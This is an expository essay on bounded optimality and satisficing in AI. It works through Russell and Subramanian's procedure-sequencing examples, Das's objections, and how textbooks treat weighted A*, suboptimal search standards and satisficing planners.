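To prove that a particular program is the best, Russell and Subramanian turned to a much simpler machine than a chess computer. It has a stock of decision procedures, each with a known running time and a known quality, which is the expected reward for following its advice. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When time is up, the agent follows the best procedure it has completed. In their example there are three:

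- r1 has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds.
- r2 has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds.
- r3 has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

With a fixed deadline, the best program is the single best procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is 6 seconds, that is r2 alone, because running r1 first would make r2 finish late.

When each second of running time reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, as when a taxi is waiting, the best program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest quality after subtracting this time cost. If the loss is 0.05 per second, r3 is worth 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, r2 0.25 and r1 0.10. Nothing will interrupt r3, so the program doesn't need an earlier answer.

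An uncertain deadline is different because a quick procedure gives the agent something to fall back on. Russell and Subramanian assumed that a signal announces the deadline when it comes, so the agent can act at once on the best advice it has. They left out the harder case with no signal, as when a researcher keeps improving a paper while a rival may be about to publish.

A program's performance profile gives the quality of its answer if it is interrupted at a given time. For r1 followed by r2, the profile is 0 for the first 2 seconds, 0.2 until second 7, and 0.5 after that. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment from 0 to 10 seconds, a program's value is the average of its profile over those 10 seconds.

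| Program | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| r2 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| r3 | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| r1, then r2 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| r1, then r3 | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |

Adding r3 after r1 and r2 makes no difference, since it would finish at 14 seconds. Russell and Subramanian correctly call r1 followed by r2 a bounded-optimal sequence, but r2 alone does equally well. The two tie because all three procedures in the example deliver 0.1 of quality per second, so the gain from having r1's answer early equals the loss from getting r2's answer late. If r1 had quality 0.3, r1 followed by r2 would score 0.30, and no single procedure would beat 0.25. With this kind of deadline, a sequence is worth having when the quick procedures give more quality per second than the slow ones.

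Some algorithms give better answers the longer they run. Dean and Boddy named them anytime algorithms in 1988, and Horvitz called them flexible. For example, a chess program that searches one move deep, then two, then three, always has a move ready. Horvitz wanted the quality of such an algorithm's answers to rise smoothly with time and converge on the exact answer. He noted that producing usable partial results usually makes the full solution slower.

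### Finding the best sequence

A worse procedure is no use after a better one, so the designer only has to consider sequences in order of increasing quality. With 40 procedures, there are still 2^40 such sequences, about a trillion. Dynamic programming avoids trying them all by filling in a table with the best value of any sequence that ends with a given procedure at a given time. It builds each entry from earlier ones by adding the rise in quality times the probability that the deadline hasn't come yet. For example, r1 finishing at 2 seconds is worth 0.16. If r2 follows and finishes at 7 seconds, it raises the quality by 0.3 in the 30 per cent of cases where there is still time, so the pair is worth 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. For 40 procedures with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, the method takes on the order of a million steps.

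Russell and Subramanian tried this on a simulated mail sorter. The machine reads the postal code on a letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. A correct bin scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the machine can also reject a letter it hasn't had time to read. They gave it 40 possible neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and assumed that accuracy rises quickly with time and then levels off. A one-second network reads 59 per cent of codes correctly and a three-second network 93 per cent.

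At six letters a minute, the rate at which both programs did best, the optimal sequence scored about 7 per cent more than the best single network on the same hardware. It rejected fewer letters, because a fast network had usually produced an answer before a slower one finished. When letters came at less regular intervals, the single network did worse and the sequence was hardly affected. The 7 per cent depends on the assumed accuracy curve, so we can infer little from it about real sorting offices. But the sequence was tested against a strong alternative, since the designers had already picked the best of the 40 networks.

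These results assume that the designer knows the quality of each procedure. Russell and Subramanian also proved a bound for procedures that a machine learns from examples. With high probability, the resulting program falls short of the optimal one by at most the error in the learned procedures plus twice the error in the estimates of their quality. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen sequence and underrate a better one. If each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best with the same running time, and each estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, the shortfall is at most 0.04. The bound assumes that the running times and the deadline distribution are known.

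### One program for every deadline

Strict bounded optimality is fragile because the best program may change if the machine is slightly faster. Russell and Subramanian dealt with this by ignoring constant factors, as computer scientists do for a similar problem with algorithms. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if there is a single constant factor such that, on a machine faster by that factor, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine, in every environment above some level of complexity. They proved that the usual idea of an optimal algorithm is a special case in which only a correct answer has value and sooner is better.

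The weaker standard allows a universal program, one that suits any kind of time pressure. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. With the three procedures above, that means running nothing, then r1, r1 again, and r3. This wastes time on the original machine, where it scores only 0.16 for the deadline between 0 and 10 seconds because r3 would finish at 11 seconds. On a machine four times as fast, it has r1's answer after half a second and r3's after 2.75 seconds. It then does at least as well at every moment as r1 followed by r2 on the original machine, and it scores 0.55 against 0.25. The best program written for the faster machine would score 0.58, only slightly more.

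The factor of four comes from doubling the time limit at each step. Suppose a rival program acts after *t* seconds. The first limit long enough to match it is less than 2*t*, and all the limits up to and including that one add up to less than twice that limit, so the total is less than 4*t*.

The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, the program stops at the signal. With a fixed time cost there is no signal, and the program isn't given the cost, so it could keep computing long after it should have acted. Theorem 9 of the paper deals with this by giving the program one extra number, which Russell and Subramanian, like Simon, call an aspiration level. This number is the quality that the best program for that time cost or deadline has reached when it acts. The universal program stops as soon as it completes a procedure of at least that quality.

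When each second deducts 0.05 from the value of the result, the best program is r3 alone, so the aspiration level is r3's quality, 0.7. On the faster machine, the universal program reaches 0.7 after 2.75 seconds and stops. Its net value after the time penalty is 0.56, compared with 0.35 for r3 on the original machine. With a fixed deadline of 6 seconds instead, the aspiration level would be 0.5, the quality of r2.

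This design uses Simon's stopping rule and is provably optimal up to a constant factor. Simon's chooser raises or lowers its standard according to how the search is going, whereas Theorem 9 requires someone to know already how well the best program would do. Anyone who knows that has solved most of the design problem. The theorem therefore supports satisficing as a way to stop, but it doesn't show an agent how to find its own standard.

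### Which problems, and who finds the program?

How well a bounded-optimal program performs depends on how accurate the designer's probabilities are. If the deadline falls between 0 and 10 seconds, r2 beats r3 by 0.25 to 0.21. If it falls between 0 and 20 seconds, r3 beats r2 by 0.455 to 0.375. A designer who assumes the shorter range when the longer one is correct will build the worse agent, even with a valid proof that it is optimal under the assumed range.

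Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, objected that there is no obvious way to decide which problems an agent should expect, and that this gets harder as the agent has more things to do. An agent that books flights and also holds conversations must divide its resources between them, so the best program overall may be worse at each task than a specialist would be. Das proposed testing agents on problems as close as possible to those they would face in real use, which is sensible engineering but does not prove that an agent is optimal. Russell and Subramanian had partly anticipated the problem. They acknowledged that their learning results need a stable environment and that this requirement is too restrictive, since what an agent learns can change the situations it gets into.

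Das's other objection was that finding the best program is itself intractable in most cases. He imagined an agent, Mary, who has to predict 100 yes-or-no outcomes and hears the right answer after each one. Updating all her beliefs exactly would take too much computation. She could run any of several standard learning methods, but none is clearly the best across different kinds of problem. Das said that this only moves the burden of being rational from the agent to its designer.

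Russell and Subramanian conceded much of this in 1995. They had dealt with only very simple agents and expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to reach for more complex ones. Even choosing a sequence of procedures can be hard. They cited a result by John Binder that if an algorithm can only look up the deadline's probabilities one time point at a time, it may need exponentially many look-ups. They responded by relaxing the standard to asymptotic bounded optimality and leaving much of the search for good designs to learning.

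Das thought bounded optimality was the right goal despite both objections. A designer solves the problem once, while a metareasoning agent would face its own version at every decision. If one program does better than another with the same resources and expected problems, the designer should use it, whether or not a still better one exists. I find this second argument the most convincing defence because it only requires comparing two programs.

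By the same comparison, a heuristic should count as good enough if no other program the agent could run would do better across all its problems. Such a heuristic is bounded optimal, however crude it looks. Das discusses a contest in which Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that a satisficing procedure matched or beat more sophisticated statistical methods.

Russell kept to the proposal in later work. In a 1997 passage that Das quotes, he wrote that at the metalevel perfect rationality is "unattainable" and calculative rationality "useless", so the designer has to step outside the agent. In 2016 he still argued that bounded optimality is closer than perfect rationality to the ordinary meaning of intelligence, and that it narrows the gap between theory and practice.

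Russell (2017) argued in *Defining Intelligence* that bounded optimality is always achievable, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so a best one must exist. He also argued that the idea of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, because it raises the question of what to do when working out what to do is impossible. He concluded that we can only ask which configuration would do best on average. The 1995 definitions don't require so strong a claim. An observer with more computing power can still identify the chess move that had the highest expected score, even if the program couldn't have found it in time.

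## How AI textbooks present good-enough choice

Russell and Peter Norvig published the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in 1995, the same year Russell and Subramanian published their definitions. More than 1,400 schools have since used the textbook. Its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents* (1995), defines an ideal rational agent as one that always takes the action expected to maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. The performance measure is an outside observer's standard of success.

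Rationality therefore depends on the performance measure and the agent's perceptions, knowledge and available actions, but not on its computing speed. In one of the chapter's examples, a man crosses a Paris street and dies when a door falls off a passing airliner. Crossing was still rational, because he could not have foreseen the accident. A pedestrian in a steel cage would have done better without being any more rational. By this definition, lacking information or equipment doesn't make an agent less rational, but calculating slowly does. A chess program can see the whole board and make any legal move, so it ought to find the best one, however long that takes.

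Russell and Norvig take the machine into account when they turn to building agents, which they describe as an architecture plus a program. A table listing the right response to everything a chess player might see would need about 35^100 entries, so the program has to calculate its responses instead. Their model of a successful program is the square-root function on a calculator, which improves a guess until its square is close enough to the number entered. For the square root of 2, starting from 1, the guesses run 1.5, 1.4167, 1.4142 and so on. If the square only had to be within 0.01 of 2, the program could stop at 1.4167. The program satisfices because it accepts a close enough guess and doesn't need the exact root.

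The definition had hardly changed by the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Russell and Norvig (2021) drop the word "ideal" but still require the action with the best expected result. They warn in the introduction that perfect rationality is not feasible in complex environments, but keep it as a starting point for theory. They refer readers to the chapters on games and on complex decisions for "limited rationality", which means acting appropriately without time for all the computations one might like. They made a larger change to the objective, which earlier editions assumed the designer supplies. In the fourth, the machine may be uncertain about what people want.

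Russell and Norvig present Simon mainly as a student of human behaviour in the fourth edition of their textbook. They say that he and Newell cared more about whether the General Problem Solver reasoned like a person than about whether it got the right answer. They introduce satisficing in a short history of economics, where they say Simon won the Nobel Prize for showing that it described people's decisions better than optimising models did. In the next sentence, they turn to AI's renewed interest in decision theory since the 1990s.

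Earlier editions discussed bounded optimality at the end of the book. In the last chapter of the 2003 edition, Russell and Norvig presented it and Simon's bounded rationality as possible goals for AI, but objected that Simon's theory does not define "good enough".

### Poole and Mackworth's four kinds of solution

David Poole and Alan Mackworth treat computational limits as a basic feature of agent design in the third edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. In the section *Agent Design Space*, they define bounded rationality as deciding on the best action an agent can find within its limits of time, memory and numerical accuracy. The term is Simon's, but their definition is closer to metareasoning than to his satisficing, in which an agent takes the first acceptable action even if it has time to find a better one.

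One AI textbook illustrates good-enough choice with an anytime algorithm whose answer improves in jumps while the penalty for waiting grows steadily. In the textbook's graph, the agent does best to act after about 2.5 units of time. After 4.3 units, it would have done better to act on its first guess. A tutoring program faces this choice when a student finishes an exercise. It can assign the best new exercise it has found so far, or keep looking for a better one while the student gets distracted. It can also avoid some of the delay by planning the next exercise while the student is still working.

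Poole and Mackworth discuss satisficing in *Designing Agents*, where they distinguish four common kinds of solution, using the example of a robot that takes out the trash.

- An **optimal** solution is the best by some measure, such as the most trash removed.
- A **satisficing** solution meets a description of what is adequate, such as three items removed.
- An **approximately optimal** solution comes close to the best, such as a route within 10 per cent of the shortest.
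- A **probable** solution is likely to be adequate, as when the robot is 80 per cent sure that it has picked up three items.

A satisficing standard can be demanding, since the robot may be told to remove all the trash. It differs from a standard of coming within 10 per cent of the best in how the robot can check it. To confirm that it has removed three items, the robot only has to count them. If it has found a route of 110 metres and the shortest is 100, the route meets the 10 per cent standard, but the robot can't confirm this just by measuring the route. It also needs some assurance that no route is shorter than 100 metres. Poole and Mackworth point out that, for some tasks, finding a solution with such a guarantee is as hard as finding the best one.

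### Weighted A*

Russell and Norvig use "satisficing" more broadly, for any solution that may be suboptimal but is good enough. Their main example is weighted A*, a variant of A* that multiplies the estimated remaining cost by a number W greater than 1:

f(n) = g(n) + W × h(n)

As before, g(n) is the cost of the path so far and h(n) is the estimated cost of the rest. A larger W makes the program favour positions that seem close to the goal, even if their g(n) is high.

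Road engineers estimate the length of a journey by scaling up the straight-line distance, because roads bend. The journey is usually 1.2 to 1.6 times as long. For two cities 10 miles apart in a straight line, 13 miles is a better guess than 10. But the higher estimate is sometimes too high, so a search that relies on it can miss the shortest path.

Suppose a traveller can go through town A, at a cost of 2 and then 3, or through town B, at a cost of 5 and then 1. The estimates of the remaining cost are exact.

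| Town | Cost so far | Remaining cost | Value in A* | Value with W = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

A* continues from A, reaches the destination at a cost of 5 and returns that route. With W = 2, the search continues from B instead and reaches the destination at a cost of 6. No distance remains to be estimated at the destination, so the finished route's value is also 6. Because this is lower than A's value of 8, the program returns the route through B without continuing from A.

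The extra cost has a limit. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost, the solution costs at most W times C*, the cost of the cheapest one. Until the search ends, some position *n* on a cheapest path is always waiting its turn, and the program has already found the cheapest way to reach it. Its value satisfies

g(n) + W × h(n) ≤ W × (g(n) + true remaining cost) = W × C*

The program always takes the position with the lowest value, so it cannot return a solution that costs more than W × C* while *n* is waiting. In the example the limit is 2 × 5 = 10, and the route costs 6.

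Weighting saves no work with only two towns, but it helps when A* would otherwise have to examine many partial solutions that all look promising. In a case adapted from Russell and Norvig, a vacuum cleaner can clean any of 20 dirty squares without moving, at a cost of 1 each. If the estimate is 0.5 for each square still dirty, every unfinished state has a value below 20, the true cost of the job, so A* expands all 1,048,575 of them before it finishes. With W = 3, cleaning a square adds 1 to the cost so far and subtracts 1.5 from the weighted estimate. The newest state therefore always has the lowest value, and the program finishes after expanding 20 states. Its solution is also optimal, because cleaning the squares costs the same in any order.

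Russell and Norvig compare A* with weighted A* on a grid with obstacles. With W = 2, weighted A* explored a seventh as many states and found a path that cost 5 per cent more, although its guarantee allowed up to 100 per cent more. One grid can't establish how much weighted A* usually reduces the number of states explored, but they report that in practice the path cost is usually much closer to the optimum than to the guaranteed limit.

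### Three standards for a search

Russell and Norvig distinguish three standards for suboptimal search. Bounded suboptimal search, which includes weighted A*, guarantees a solution whose cost is within some factor of the optimum. Bounded-cost search looks for a solution below a fixed cost. Unbounded-cost search accepts a solution of any cost, as long as it can find one quickly.

| Standard | Route costing 5 | Route costing 6 | Route costing 12 |
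|---|---|---|---|
| Within twice the optimum | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Below a fixed cost of 6 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Any solution | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Only the fixed cost limit matches Simon's aspiration level directly, because it is set in advance and the program can compare its current solution's cost with it. A program that accepts any solution does not judge solutions by cost. The Logic Theorist, for example, accepted any valid proof, however long.

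The standards also respond differently when costs change. If the cost of every road triples, the optimal route costs 15. A search that accepts any route within twice the optimum now accepts costs up to 30 without adjustment, while a search with a fixed limit of 6 finds no acceptable route. Simon's chooser would lower its aspiration level after failing for a while, but bounded-cost search has no such step, so someone has to raise the limit.

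In lecture slides on search, the computer scientist Wheeler Ruml defines these problems by what the program should minimise. Whether the cost limit is relative or fixed, the program should minimise the time it takes to find an acceptable solution. This adds a useful criterion to Simon's rule without changing what counts as acceptable, since a designer comparing two programs that both stop at the first acceptable option will still prefer the faster one.

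### Satisficing planners

Planning programs look for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Researchers call a planner "optimal" if it guarantees the best plan and "satisficing" if it doesn't. A satisficing planner can return any plan that works, without having to rule out better ones as an optimal planner must.

The choice of search method depends on whether a programmer wants an optimal or a satisficing planner. According to *Search Algorithms*, a set of university course slides, optimal planning requires systematic methods, which keep track of all the alternatives. Satisficing planners have also succeeded with local search, which keeps only one or a few current states. Heuristics help both kinds of planner, but satisficing planners far more. Even with a good estimate, A* has to expand every reachable state whose value is below the optimal cost, because any of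 them might lead to a better plan, while a satisficing planner can skip them.

Competitions, however, can score one working plan above another. In the satisficing track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, a planner's score on each problem was the cost of a reference plan divided by the cost of the planner's lowest-cost plan, or zero if it found none. If the reference plan costs 5, a plan costing 6 scores 0.83 and one costing 10 scores 0.5. A planner that stops at its first plan therefore loses points if it could have found a lower-cost one in the time left. The competition's agile track, which scored only how quickly a planner found any plan, was closer to Simon's rule of stopping at the first acceptable option.

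### Did the textbooks keep Simon's idea?

Russell and Subramanian had complained that satisficing gave designers no general framework. The textbooks partly supplied one. Each of the three search standards is precise enough that one can prove a program meets it, and the proof for weighted A* takes only a few lines.

But much of this precision comes from measuring a choice by its distance from the best one, a standard Simon wanted to do without. Outside textbooks, Schut and Wooldridge (2002) also use this standard in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*. They describe bounded rationality as research on algorithms that come within a set margin of the optimum or find it with a set probability, and they credit Simon with starting it. On the same page, they report his view that organisms satisfice and do not optimise.

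Simon gave up the optimum as a standard because real choosers can't calculate it, and weighted A* doesn't calculate it either. It returned the route with a cost of 6, guaranteed to be at most twice the optimum, without calculating that the best route had a cost of 5. Only the proof of the guarantee refers to the optimum, so a program can meet a standard defined by the optimum without the impossible computations that Simon objected to.

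Guaranteeing a solution within a set factor of the best requires information that Simon's choosers often lack. Costs must be in a single unit, and the estimate of the remaining cost must never exceed the true one. Route-finding on a map meets both requirements, because costs are distances and the straight-line distance is never longer than the road. Simon's job seeker, who cares about salary, climate and prestige, has no single unit for judging whether a job is within 10 per cent of the best. A house seller can compare offers in dollars, but a relative standard can still be useless. If offers range from $10,000 to $20,000, a seller who accepts anything within a factor of two of the highest possible offer would accept the first one.

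Poole and Mackworth's definition of a satisficing solution works in both cases because it requires only a description of what is adequate, and it keeps Simon's idea intact. Russell and Norvig use the term more broadly, to include solutions that are close to optimal, so a student who learns it from weighted A* could easily think it means "almost the best", which Simon never required.

Neither definition covers where the standard should come from. Someone still has to choose the value of W, the cost limit or the number of items of trash, just as someone had to choose the house seller's minimum price. Simon's adjustable aspiration level was at least a partial answer to this problem, but neither textbook includes it in its definition.
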